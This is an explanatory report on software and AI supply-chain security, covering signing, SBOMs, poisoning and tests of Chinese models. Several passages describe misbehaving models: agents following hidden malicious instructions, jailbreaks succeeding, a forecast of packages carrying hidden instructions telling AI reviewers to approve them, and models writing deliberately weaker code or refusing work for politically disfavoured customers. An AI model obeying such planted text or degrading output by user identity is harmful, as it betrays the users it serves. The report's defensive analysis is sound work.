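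Adebayo (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that the affected packages had more than 10 million downloads in total. That averages under 7,000 each, so most were probably minor, but Bloom blocked a customer's AI agent that was trying to install one.

GitHub released a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom's report. A new trusted publishing setting now expires unless the project publishes successfully within 48 hours, as Smith (2026) explains in *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations*. A successful release presumably lets npm tie the setting to one particular repository. The rule also removes settings that a maintainer created and forgot, which nobody would otherwise have reason to check.

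### A genuine signature on LiteLLM 1.107.0

The signature on the malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026 correctly identified the project's pipeline, but it could not show that LiteLLM's developers had written the code or wanted it released.

Comparing the release with the public source code would have exposed the change. Singh found that the label for version 1.107.0 on GitHub pointed to code whose version number was 1.108.0. The source files in the release matched a later state of the project except for five edited files. One of them contained a line, found in no public version of the code, that added the attacker's folder to the finished package.

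The other four edits were harmless and also appeared in LiteLLM's legitimate releases. A strict comparison would therefore have raised an alarm at every release, and users might have learned to ignore it. The check is useful only if a project publishes exactly the source it builds from. Independent rebuilders can then compile the public code on their own machines and look for differences. They would have caught this attack, since the malicious folder existed only in the attacker's copy.

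Newer SLSA rules also cover the source code. They call for a record of whether a change went through the required review and whether the repository's protections were on at the time. Such a record for LiteLLM's release repository might have shown that somebody had switched the protections off.

### How to sign a model

Publishers on a model hub can write anything on a model's description page, and users have to take it on trust, as they did with package registries before those adopted signing. Researchers have also found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face tokens. Many attacks on hubs rely on deceiving people, so no technical measure is likely to prevent them all.

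The case for signing models therefore rests on detection. If publishers sign every upload and a public log records the signatures, a hub cannot quietly give one customer a different file, and a publisher can see releases made in its name. Hubs could make signing and logging the default, because publishers already log in to upload. Hugging Face has long let publishers sign changes with keys they manage themselves, but researchers who checked in 2023 and 2024 found that fewer than 2% of its models used the option. Sceptics reply that AI tools are changing too fast to settle on one method, and that the checks would cost too much.

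The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a method that answers the objection about cost. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announces tools that handle models of any file format and size. A large model may consist of dozens of files, including weights, settings and the tokenizer. The software hashes each file, lists the hashes beside the file names in a manifest, and signs the manifest. A user who repeats the hashing and compares the results can detect a change to any file.

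A computer can cut very large files into pieces and hash the pieces in parallel. Hashing and signing the 2.3 terabytes of files for Llama 3.1 405B, one of Meta's largest open-weight models, takes about 32 minutes on a powerful server, of which signing takes less than a second. NVIDIA already signs models in its catalogue.

The manifest protects only the files it lists. Arif and colleagues point out that existing integrity checks rarely cover prompt templates and settings files. Signing the whole folder covers these files too, but not any wrapper code the shop gets from somewhere else.

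### Why a signed model can still contain a backdoor

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) says a signature confirms that a model is "exactly what was intended by its creators". That is true only if the creators control the signing process and know what they are signing. A developer who didn't know that the training data contained 250 poisoned documents would still sign the resulting model. A malicious publisher could also sign a backdoored model, and the signature would be equally valid.

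Rebuild tests exactly reproduce more than 96% of the packages in a recent version of Debian. Retraining a model is too expensive for a routine check, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists reasons why the retrained model may still differ from the original, including randomness in training and adjustments for particular hardware.

Even the order of additions can change the result, because computers round as they go. A computer that keeps four digits rounds 1,000 + 0.4 to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8 and rounds to 1,001. Training involves an enormous number of such sums, and processors working in parallel may not do them in the same order twice. An exact match between the original and retrained models would not rule out poisoning either, because retraining on the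 same poisoned data can produce the same backdoor.

Developers can commit to their training data by publishing a single hash of the whole dataset. They can later prove whether a particular document was in it without revealing the rest. If somebody discovers a poisoned document, users could find out which models had trained on it. The hash does not prove that the developer used that dataset to train the model. Cryptographic methods exist for proving this, but none is yet practical for large models.

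Many users run a quantized copy of a model instead of the signed file. Someone, often unconnected to the original developer, makes this copy by rounding the weights to fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller computer. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories in the GGUF format to see whether an outsider could recreate the quantized file from what the publisher disclosed. None recorded everything needed, partly because GGUF has no place to record the software and hardware settings that affect the result.

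Some quantized files can be checked by recreating them. Liu and Tsai tried this with eight files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. After they supplied two missing details, a rounding setting and the exact recipe for each part of the model, seven of the eight matched the originals exactly on one common type of processor. A single rounding setting also made the results agree across all the machines they tested, with almost no loss of quality. Publishers could make many quantized models checkable with little effort.

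If the person who quantized the model signs the copy, users know who made it, but not whether it is faithful to the original. They can find out by recreating the file from the original weights and comparing the two. This does not protect against an attacker who designed the original weights to misbehave only after honest quantization, because the recreated file would still match.

### Attacks against defences

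The table assumes that users actually carry out the checks.

| Attack | Signature and build record | Trusted publishing | Independent rebuild | Fixed versions and a waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen publishing token | Helps if users require a record from the usual pipeline | Removes the stored token | Reveals the added code | Usually helps |
| Compromised pipeline | Level 3 stops some attacks; an owner can still redirect the build | No help | Reveals code missing from the public source | Usually helps |
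| Earned trust | No help if the insider's release follows the rules | No help | Reveals only what the insider left out of the public source | Helps only if the wait is long |
| Swapped model file | Works if users know the right publisher | Does not apply | Rarely possible | A recorded hash reveals the swap |
| Poisoned data | No help | Does not apply | Repeats the poisoning | No help |

Attacks that use earned trust or poisoned data are the hardest to deal with, because the harmful material enters before anyone signs anything. In the XZ attack, a rebuild from the public repository would have exposed the script missing from it, but Jia Tan could have put the script there and hoped that nobody understood it. After attackers compromised Axios, a popular JavaScript package, Adventures in Nodeland's *Why "Trusted Publishing" Can't Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026) made the related objection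 that proof of who published a release is of little help if someone has deceived that person.

### Fixed versions and waiting periods

A project can take two simpler measures that do not depend on what the publisher signs: pinning its dependencies to exact versions, for example with a lockfile, and refusing any release younger than a set age.

LiteLLM's own pipeline did neither when it fetched the malicious version of Trivy in March, and it also did not check the file's hash, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. Pinning to a tag would not have protected users of trivy-action, because the attackers had moved its tags. Pinning to a hash avoids this, since new code has a new hash.

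The October attack gives a rough idea of how much pinning helps. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version, as Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. At the 3.4 million downloads a day reported in March, LiteLLM would normally have had about 245,000 in the 104 minutes before PyPI blocked the release:

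3,400,000 × 104 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 245,000

The malicious version therefore accounted for only about a fifth of the expected downloads. Pinned versions are a likely reason, though the daily download rate may have changed since March, and the attack came before dawn in California.

Waiting before installation would have protected the rest. Waiting afterward is too late, because the attacker was already testing stolen Amazon credentials about four and a half hours after the upload. A one-day wait would also have avoided the malicious mistralai release, and a one-week wait would have avoided the fake Qwen2 model. Neither would have kept out the first backdoored version of XZ, which was available for 34 days.

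If everyone waited, fewer people would run new releases and notice something odd, as Callum McMahon did in March. But researchers and automated scanners examine packages without waiting, and they found the TanStack and October LiteLLM attacks quickly. npm has begun to build a similar pause into publishing. Maintainers who stage a release can now approve it only after a malware scan finishes.

The main drawback is slower repairs. A week's wait without exceptions would have left the LiteLLM gateway exposed for more than five days after attackers began exploiting the April flaw. Before making an exception for an urgent fix, the shop should look for a notice somewhere other than the publisher's own release page, since an attacker can label a malicious version an urgent fix.

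## What does a list of ingredients reveal about software and models?

An urgent fix helps only people who know that they use the flawed component. Most applications contain many components that their developers never chose, so few teams could say from memory whether theirs includes a particular one. They can check in an SBOM, a machine-readable list of an application's components.

### From a list to an alert

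Developers rarely write an SBOM by hand. A tool can generate one before the build by reading the project's files. These usually include a manifest that lists direct dependencies and their accepted versions, and sometimes a lockfile with the exact versions. A tool can also record what the pipeline fetches during the build, or examine the finished program.

Each entry normally gives a component's name, its version, the components it depends on and a standard identifier called a package URL. For version 77.0.3 of setuptools, a Python packaging tool, the identifier is `pkg:pypi/setuptools@77.0.3`. A scanner sends these identifiers to a vulnerability database such as OSV, which returns the known flaws for each.

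A component's version number affects which vulnerabilities a search returns. In *Beyond Compliance*, Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) searched OSV for that exact version of setuptools and found two vulnerabilities. Without the version number, OSV returned six, four of which did not apply.

Suppose researchers announce a flaw in versions 3.0 to 3.4 of an invented library called parcel-reader. A company that runs 120 applications keeps an SBOM for every release in a database. It queries the database and finds within minutes that nine applications contain the library, six of them in an affected version. In four of those six, the library is a transitive dependency, and the SBOMs show which direct dependency brought it in. The company still has to confirm that those releases are the ones it is running.

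The other company has no SBOMs. Its staff must find the code for each application, work out its dependency tree and write to the suppliers of any software whose code they don't have. At 45 minutes per application, searching all 120 takes 90 hours of work. Attackers were exploiting the April 2026 flaw in the LiteLLM gateway within about 36 hours.

A match doesn't prove that an application is at risk, because the application may never use the flawed part of the library. The application's producer can report this in a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) document, a machine-readable notice about whether a flaw affects a product. But *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) points out that VEX is only a format. The producer still has to do the analysis, and the buyer has to trust it.

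### What the 2026 minimum adds

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies from 14 countries agreed on what a software bill of materials (SBOM) should contain. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), dated 29 July, replaces another US agency's 2021 list and raises the number of data fields from seven to 17.

| Subject | Kept from 2021, some with changes | New in 2026 |
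|---|---|---|
| Each component | Name, version, producer (formerly "supplier"), identifiers, dependency relationships | Hash, hash algorithm, licence |
| The SBOM itself | Author, time of the last update | Author's signature, SBOM version, format name, format version, tool name, tool version, stage at which the author made the list |

A buyer can use the hash to check that an installed file is the one on the list, even if another file has the same name and version. The licence shows the terms on which the buyer may use the component. The stage at which the list was made matters because a list made from source code can include components that the build leaves out, or miss some that the build adds.

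The signature doesn't show that the list was originally correct, and CISA's minimum elements don't include checks of accuracy or completeness.

Perhaps the most demanding change is that the list should now include every component, however many steps away, rather than only top-level dependencies as in the 2021 version. CISA wants buyers to be able to conclude that a newly announced flaw doesn't affect a product if the flawed component isn't on the product's list. The list's authors should also mark whether a missing detail is unknown to them or deliberately withheld. The document is guidance and creates no legal duty.

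CISA justifies the stricter approach partly by saying that the tools have improved, and writes that recipients "can expect SBOM data to be accurate". Recent tests of those tools give much less reason to expect accurate data.

### Why two tools produce two lists

Bhuiyan and colleagues compared four SBOM tools on 600 popular projects, 200 in each of three languages. For Python, they installed each project's dependencies and recorded what was installed. They used Java's own dependency resolver for Java and lockfiles for JavaScript. The table gives the average share of a project's real components that each tool listed.

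| Tool | Python | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's built-in tool | 57.3% | 38.2% | 86.7% |
| Microsoft SBOM Tool | 66.4% | 98.4% | 80.3% |
| Trivy | 32.3% | 54.9% | 26.5% |
| Syft | 34.1% | 36.9% | 40.0% |

A longer list can be less accurate. GitHub's tool listed more Python components than Microsoft's, but on average 33.7% of its entries matched the reference, compared with 44.4% for Microsoft's. If GitHub's tool can't tell which version of a component a project uses, it lists that component but omits everything that component depends on. Unclear versions are common. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) reports that 74.4% of the dependencies found while building one of its test sets had no explicit version.

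Some disagreements come from different ideas of what belongs on the list. Prado, Boinot and colleagues (*Mind the Gap*, 2026) ran three tools on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects, after creating a fresh lockfile for each. In JavaScript, cdxgen found 98.72% of the components in the lockfiles, Syft 43.78% and Trivy 32.71%. Syft and Trivy found fewer mainly because they leave out many development dependencies, the packages that programmers use to write and test software but don't ship with it.

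That choice is reasonable for a buyer who wants to know what runs on its servers, but poor for a company worried about its own developers' computers. Projects normally use ESLint, the JavaScript checker, as a development dependency, and installing it also installs keyv, the library where the ChainDrop worm began. An SBOM that covers only shipped components could therefore omit keyv even though every developer on the project had installed it. Prado and colleagues suggest labeling each entry with its purpose in a standard way, so that users can filter the list.

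A missing lockfile is a worse problem. Without one, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs, which a careless reader could mistake for proof that an application has no dependencies.

Tools can list a project's components very accurately when they have a lockfile. Zhou and colleagues gave Syft and Trivy more than 1,900 lockfiles from Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP projects, and both tools listed every component and version correctly. The test was easy because the lockfiles also served as the answer key, so the tools only had to copy a good list rather than reconstruct one. Prado and colleagues found that Trivy covered only about 84% of Rust components, perhaps because they tested a later version.

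Creating a missing lockfile isn't always easy either. Zhou and colleagues automatically generated lockfiles for 96.4% of the Rust projects that lacked one, but for only 19.1% of the Python projects that did, because Python projects use many incompatible build tools. The online shop can avoid the problem by keeping a lockfile for its chatbot from the start.

The newer fields are often blank. None of the three tools that Prado and colleagues tested named a component's supplier. Only cdxgen supplied hashes or recorded the stage at which it made the list, and Trivy gave no licences. The team ran these tests before CISA published the final elements, so newer versions may do better. Bhuiyan and colleagues examined 10,000 SBOMs from GitHub's tool, and none met even the older 2021 minimum standard, because they all lacked the supplier.

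### Nine real problems in 113 alerts

Even an accurate SBOM can lead to a lot of wasted work. Zhou and colleagues fed their lockfile-based SBOMs to two vulnerability scanners, then checked the alerts for 16 projects by hand. Of the 113 alerts, 104 (92.0%) were false alarms, mostly because the project never called the vulnerable code. In 12 of the projects, every alert was false.

Sixteen projects are too few to establish a general rate. A warning that is irrelevant now can also become relevant if a programmer later starts using the flawed function. But developers who receive a dozen irrelevant warnings for each useful one may stop reading the warnings.

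Tracing which functions a program calls removed 61.9% of the false alarms. This is hard to automate because public vulnerability notices often don't identify the flawed function. For a small project, installing the fixed version may take less time than checking whether the flaw matters.

### The ingredients of a model

An ordinary SBOM can list a model as a file, but it has no place for the model's training data or the base model it was fine-tuned from. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which brings together national cyber agencies, published minimum elements for an SBOM for AI. They build on *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Germany's cyber agency, BSI, released with its partners the previous June. The new elements are voluntary and add to the ordinary SBOM. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*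 (2026), France's cyber agency, ANSSI, says it expects them to change as the technology does.

There are 50 elements in seven groups, which the G7 calls clusters.

| Cluster | Elements | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The list itself: its author, signature, date and the tool that made it |
| System | 9 | The whole application, including its parts, how data moves between them and its intended use |
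| Models | 13 | Each model's name, version, hash, licence, training methods and parent models |
| Datasets | 10 | The origin, content, sensitivity, licence and hash of the data |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware that the system needs |
| Security | 4 | Protective measures, certificates, and where to find known vulnerabilities |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Results of security tests, and operating figures such as uptime |

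Suppose the online shop licenses its chatbot to a second shop. A shortened SBOM for the invented model might contain the entries below. SHA-256 is a common method of computing a hash.

| Element | Entry | What the second shop can check |
|---|---|---|
| Author and signature (metadata) | The first shop, 3 November 2026 | The signature, if it knows the first shop's signing identity |
| Data flow (system) | Customer's question and order record go to the model; the answer returns | Partly, by watching network connections |
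| Model hash (models) | SHA-256: 7c1e…b409 | Fully, by hashing the file it received |
| Model properties (models) | 7 billion parameters | Fully, by inspecting the file |
| Parent model (models) | A hobbyist's customer-service model | Partly, by comparing the two sets of weights |
| Training method (models) | Three passes of fine-tuning | Hardly at all |
| Data origin (datasets) | 18,000 customer conversations, without names | Nothing, unless the first shop shares the data |
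| Dataset hash (datasets) | SHA-256: e05a…11f7 | Nothing without the data |
| Software (infrastructure) | Python, PyTorch, Transformers | Fully, on its own server |
| Controls (security) | The chatbot cannot issue refunds | Mostly, by reading the settings and trying it |
| Security test (performance indicators) | Resisted 480 of 500 attempts to mislead it | Only by repeating the test |

The model hash is the strongest entry, but it would still match if 250 of the 18,000 conversations were poisoned. The dataset hash is weaker because it can't show that the first shop trained the model on that data.

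The training entries are therefore the producer's unverified claims, and the first shop may only be repeating what the hobbyist wrote. Written claims are still somewhat useful. The second shop can make them part of the contract, and if someone later finds poisoned data in a public dataset, people can search for every model whose producer reported using it.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says SBOM authors who don't have the model file should mark its hash as unknown, so some lists will lack even the hash. The group considered adding an element for how much an AI system can decide on its own, but left it out, partly because countries may handle the question differently. It also accepts that an SBOM for AI achieves little unless users connect it to vulnerability scanners and security notices.

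### What model publishers actually disclose

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated SBOMs for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The tool they used gave the SBOMs an average completeness score of 54.31 out of 100, and the highest score was 68.7.

The tool could always fill in the basic fields, such as the model's name and version. About 73% of the lists gave a licence, but only 39% named a dataset, 17% described technical limitations and 10% assessed safety risks. Nearly every list had a description, but only 211 of them (0.22%) contained more than placeholder text. Models with both a linked research paper and a named dataset were much better documented, with 49% describing limitations compared with 7% of models with neither.

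The tool probably caused some of the blanks. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, which is hard to believe with so many publishers, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may have affected the results. The score can also be too high, because publishers get credit for naming a dataset whether or not the name is correct. The fields the study counted don't include a hash of the weights, which is one of the easiest entries for a buyer to check.

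### Who uses the lists?

An SBOM protects people only if someone queries it, and sceptics say that many buyers file the lists away. Reliable figures are hard to find. CISA refers to a growing number of organisations that use SBOMs but doesn't count them. For AI, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) looks at both supply and demand to find ways to spread the practice.

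The benefit of an SBOM depends heavily on the buyer's size. The first shop, which has a single chatbot, can search its lockfile for a component's name and learn almost as much as it would from an SBOM. A hospital or bank with hundreds of products from outside suppliers can't do that, because it doesn't have their lockfiles. Such a buyer gains the most from SBOMs, though it is also the most reliant on suppliers to make them accurately.

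### A malicious component looks like any other entry

SBOMs do little to stop an attack that nobody has discovered. If a company had built an application with LiteLLM 1.107.0 in the first minutes after its release, the SBOM would have listed the package's name, version and hash correctly. No database yet listed the version as malicious, and even a provenance attestation would have pointed to LiteLLM's real pipeline.

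The list becomes useful once someone reports a problem with a component. Databases such as OSV record malicious releases as well as accidental vulnerabilities, so checking the list against them finds both compromised and flawed libraries. These checks can remain useful long after the first report. Copies of the XZ backdoor remained in public system images more than a year after its discovery, and an accurate SBOM for each image would have shown the affected version.

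An SBOM for a finished product can still miss computers compromised in a short attack. If a developer installed LiteLLM 1.107.0 on a laptop and replaced it with a clean version an hour later, the next release's SBOM would list only the clean version, even though the attacker might already have the developer's passwords. To find that laptop, the company would need records of what each computer installed and when.

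## Why are governments concerned?

Companies track their software components mainly to protect themselves, but governments have wider concerns. A fault in one component can disrupt many essential services at once, and some of the people who plant such faults work for foreign governments. Without government intervention, buyers and sellers also tend to spend too little on prevention, and a country can come to depend on suppliers it does not control.

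### One component in thousands of organisations

Two incidents a year apart brought the subject into national policy. In 2020, about 18,000 customers of SolarWinds installed updates to its network management program to which intruders had added their own code. The intruders then went further into the networks of about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies, including the Treasury. Nobody noticed for months, until the security company FireEye investigated a break-in on its own network that December. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. In May 2021, a presidential order made software supply chains a federal concern.

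Log4Shell, disclosed in December 2021, was an accidental flaw in Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to log events. If a program logged text in a certain format, Log4j would contact a server named in the text and run code from it. An attacker could put that text in a username or a chat message. Volunteers maintained the library, and many organisations had it only as a transitive dependency, so they did not know whether they were exposed. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported in 2022 that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours on its response, roughly a year's work for 18 people.

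Both cases also show that wide exposure does not always lead to equally wide harm. The SolarWinds intruders went on to target about 0.6% of the customers who had installed their code, though they picked valuable ones. When the review board reported, it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j.

Governments have reason to worry about many organisations failing together, even if the average damage is no higher. Suppose specialists can restore five hospitals a week. If 100 hospitals are attacked at different times over several years, each gets help almost immediately, but if one shared component brings down all 100 on the same day, the last hospital waits 20 weeks.

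Hospitals still have good reason to share code. If each wrote its own logging library, there would be many more flaws and far fewer people looking for them. With a shared library, one fix can protect everyone who installs it. Sharing a component becomes dangerous when hospitals don't know where it is installed or can't update it quickly.

### When the attacker works for a state

The SolarWinds attack was espionage, but states can also use the supply chain to raise money. The news site MeriTalk reported that on 29 July 2026 Amazon linked attacks on four npm packages to one North Korean group, whose names include Sapphire Sleet and BlueNoroff. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* describes the campaign as financially motivated.

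| Date | Package | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | typo-crypto | The group added a malicious file, but few people downloaded it |
| September 2025 | debug and chalk | The group deceived a trusted maintainer and published malicious updates |
| March 2026 | axios | The group used the same approach on a package with more than 100 million downloads a week |

AWS thinks typo-crypto was a rehearsal. Its malicious file imitated the well-known package core-js and did nothing until it received an input beginning with a particular number. It then downloaded a second program for the victim's operating system.

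The malicious versions of debug and chalk reached roughly one in ten cloud environments within two hours, according to research by the security company Wiz that AWS cites. AWS does not estimate how much the group stole.

AWS has "medium confidence" in the attribution, which it bases on similar methods, reused code and an analysis of the servers that controlled the malware. Some of the similarities are weak evidence. All the campaigns used scripts that run on installation, for example, but so did most of the compromised versions of legitimate packages in the Databricks study. Reused code and servers are better evidence, though attackers can copy code that others have published. The axios attribution has some outside support, because Google had already attributed that attack to a North Korean group that overlaps with the one AWS identified, as SC Media reports. The link to the other three packages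 depends on AWS's own analysis.

AWS also warns that generative AI helps attackers. Broken language, thin documentation or code copied from earlier malware used to reveal malicious packages. An attacker can now generate thousands of lines of tidy code, a plausible project history and invented maintainers. AWS expects more malicious packages to contain hidden instructions for AI reviewers to approve them. These warnings concern attackers in general and are partly forecasts. The post gives no evidence that the North Korean group used AI in the four attacks, so Udinmwen's headline about AI giving North Korean hackers an advantage goes beyond Amazon's evidence.

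Whether an attacker works for a state matters partly because a state can pay people to wait. AWS describes attackers who maintain useful packages for months before they misuse them, and the attack on XZ Utils took even longer, although nobody has publicly established who was behind it. Attribution also matters to governments because they can respond to a foreign state with sanctions or diplomacy, which a company cannot do. It may hardly matter to a victim, because criminals such as TeamPCP steal the same tokens by the same methods as state attackers, and the same defences work against both.

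### Who pays for shared code?

Even without hostile states, companies have an economic reason to invest too little in security. Suppose 10,000 companies use a free library with a flaw that costs each of them an average of $500 a year. A $200,000 audit would find the flaw and save them $5 million a year in total. But a company that paid for the audit by itself would spend $200,000 to save $500 a year. Each company does better if it lets another one pay, which economists call free riding, so the audit may never happen.

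Many rich companies rely on PHP, yet a German public agency paid for its 2024 audit. XZ Utils, another open source project, depended on an unpaid maintainer.

Charging for software does not solve the problem. SolarWinds had thousands of paying customers, but they could not see how well it protected its build platform. If buyers cannot tell a careful producer from a careless one, the careful producer cannot charge more for its extra work and may lose sales to a cheaper rival. The economist George Akerlof described this effect in 1970, using the example of used cars. Some losses also fall on people who had no part in the purchase, such as the online shop's customers if its chatbot leaks their addresses.

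The main argument against government action is that big companies have enough at stake to pay for shared code themselves. AWS says it started Akrites, a project to defend important open source software, with the Linux Foundation and others in 2026. It also says that it and other organisations have together invested $12.5 million in defending open source against AI-driven attacks. Split among 100 critical projects, that would be $125,000 each, enough to make a real difference, but it would be only about $33 each for the 378,573 Python packages in the *PyPitfall* study.

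Voluntary funding can therefore protect a few well-known projects, but it is less likely to reach a small library such as keyv, which most of its users never chose and may never have heard of. Public funding has limits too, because officials also have to guess which obscure package will matter next. Legal duties could make things worse if they fell on volunteers, who can stop maintaining their software.

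### Dependence on a few suppliers

A supplier that many people cannot easily replace has power over them, and so does the government of the country where it operates. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's advice on AI supply chains lists ownership as a risk for this reason, noting that control of a supplier can change.

A service that distributes components can have power over their users, as can a component's author. Microsoft owns GitHub, which runs npm, so one American company controls both the main host for open source code and the main registry for JavaScript packages. In 2019 GitHub restricted the accounts of developers in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with US sanctions. Public code stayed available, but many developers lost access to their private projects.

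American officials' concerns about models are mostly about China. According to *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026), Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because automated systems fetch the same model repeatedly. But Luria also names products built on Chinese models, including the coding tool Cursor, which uses a model from Moonshot, and Airbnb's customer service, which uses Alibaba's Qwen.

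After a seven-month investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China compared Chinese models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Small American telephone companies kept buying the equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees expect a similar pattern with models, in which Chinese developers sell at a loss with state support, customers build products on the models, and the developers then offer less generous terms. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Replacing a model can take months, and tracing one is difficult because other developers can adapt and rename it.

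The comparison with Huawei is weaker in one respect, because no government can switch off a model or raise the price of running it once the shop has downloaded it. The supplier still has leverage over the next version and over customers who use the model through its online service. Beijing could restrict future releases, and the House committees cite reports that it has considered doing so for its most advanced models. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability" in a July 2026 speech, and concludes that China has not decided how to balance the two.

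Customers of American companies are similarly exposed. *AI Export Controls Fail Their First Real Test* (Tech Times, June 2026) reported that the US government had banned global access to two of Anthropic's models. If that report is accurate, a foreign company that had built its product on either model could have lost access to the model overnight, while users of a downloaded Chinese model would have kept theirs.

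### What tests of Chinese models have found

Dependence would be more dangerous if a supplier had tampered with its models. Several teams have tested Chinese models for weaknesses, but most of the tests could not have shown whether the weaknesses were deliberate.

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working with. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the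 American models.

The first two results are serious security weaknesses that a company should consider when choosing a model for an agent. They are what one would expect from a developer that put less effort into safeguards, and CAISI's published findings do not include evidence of a backdoor. CAISI has a declared interest in the comparison, since its task includes securing American leadership in AI.

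Later results suggest that these weaknesses are not inherent to Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested 31 publicly known ways of hijacking an agent on a newer Chinese model, and none succeeded. Attacks that CAISI's own software developed for each model did work, but GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as closed American ones. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of the ten tasks that involved building an attack program.

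Two other official evaluations from 2026 did not test for tampering. CAISI (2026) measured the ability and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it placed about eight months behind the leading American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured how well Moonshot's model could attack other systems. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused Chinese companies of copying American models, which is a separate issue from tampering.

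Three companies have tested whether a model writes less secure code for some customers than for others, which would be closer to a backdoor. Their studies are CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* and Luria's study for the AI company Hirundo.

| Test | Models | How the testers judged the code | Largest gap they highlight |
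|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | DeepSeek-R1 and several others | Another language model scored 30,250 answers from each model | Severe flaws in 27.2% of answers for a Tibetan industrial system, against 19% normally |
| Booz Allen | Four Chinese, one American | Several methods, applied to 1,016 of 3,389 runs | One Chinese model produced 130% more flaws for the US government |
| Luria | Qwen3-Coder | Working attacks on running apps, 190 for each named customer | Hong Kong democracy group's apps 28% more likely to leak users' secrets |

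CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 the same 50 programming tasks with 121 different descriptions of the customer, and repeated each request five times. Each description produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 answers, about 20 more than the normal rate would give. A few of the 121 descriptions could stand out by chance, but CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code with mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. A pattern across related topics is more convincing than any single figure. A language model scored the answers, and its verdicts on which code was vulnerable matched a human's in 91% of a sample of 85.

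DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, sometimes after working out a detailed plan. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It finds it more plausible that training the model to follow the Party's positions taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this affected the code it wrote.

Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, found that three of four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user seemed to work for the US government, while the American model did not. The models generated no backdoors. Refusals removed 70% of runs from the scoring, so the remaining code may not be typical. The report is also inconsistent about refusals. According to its text, every Chinese model refused every China-related request in one test, but no model in its chart has a refusal rate above 80%.

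Luria's test is stricter because it counts a flaw only if an attack works on a running app. Qwen3-Coder's apps for an American defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than those for a Chinese one. Telling the model to write secure code did not close the gap between the American contractor and neutral customers. Hirundo then altered the weights to remove the Party's influence, and the gaps disappeared. Hirundo sells this treatment, so independent replication would be valuable.

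Luria calls the two earlier studies "early evidence of backdoors". A backdoor in the usual sense has a trigger that somebody chose, and none of the three tests shows that anyone did so. This distinction matters a great deal to a government deciding whether it is dealing with sabotage or a side effect of censorship, though it matters less to a Uyghur organisation whose website has no working login.

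### Does openness make a component safer?

Defenders of open source argue that anyone can inspect an open component, run it on their own machines and carry on without its supplier. This is true of code. Freund could trace the XZ backdoor to its source because he had the files, and if a maintainer disappears, other programmers can continue the project from the published code. But someone still has to do the inspecting. PHP's developers left a known memory fault unrepaired for two years, even though the source code was public the whole time.

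Inspection is much less useful for a model's weights. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that malicious changes to a model can be hard to detect before testing. But open weights make better tests possible. CrowdStrike established that DeepSeek-R1's refusals came from the model itself by running it without the filters of DeepSeek's online service. Hirundo could change the weights and test the result. Customers of a closed model can do neither, so they have to trust its developer.

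Model weights, like open source code, can be run locally. A shop that did this would keep its customer conversations on its own server, and a foreign supplier could not cut off the service. But running a model locally does not make its output safe, because a security hole in a program the model writes is there wherever the model ran.

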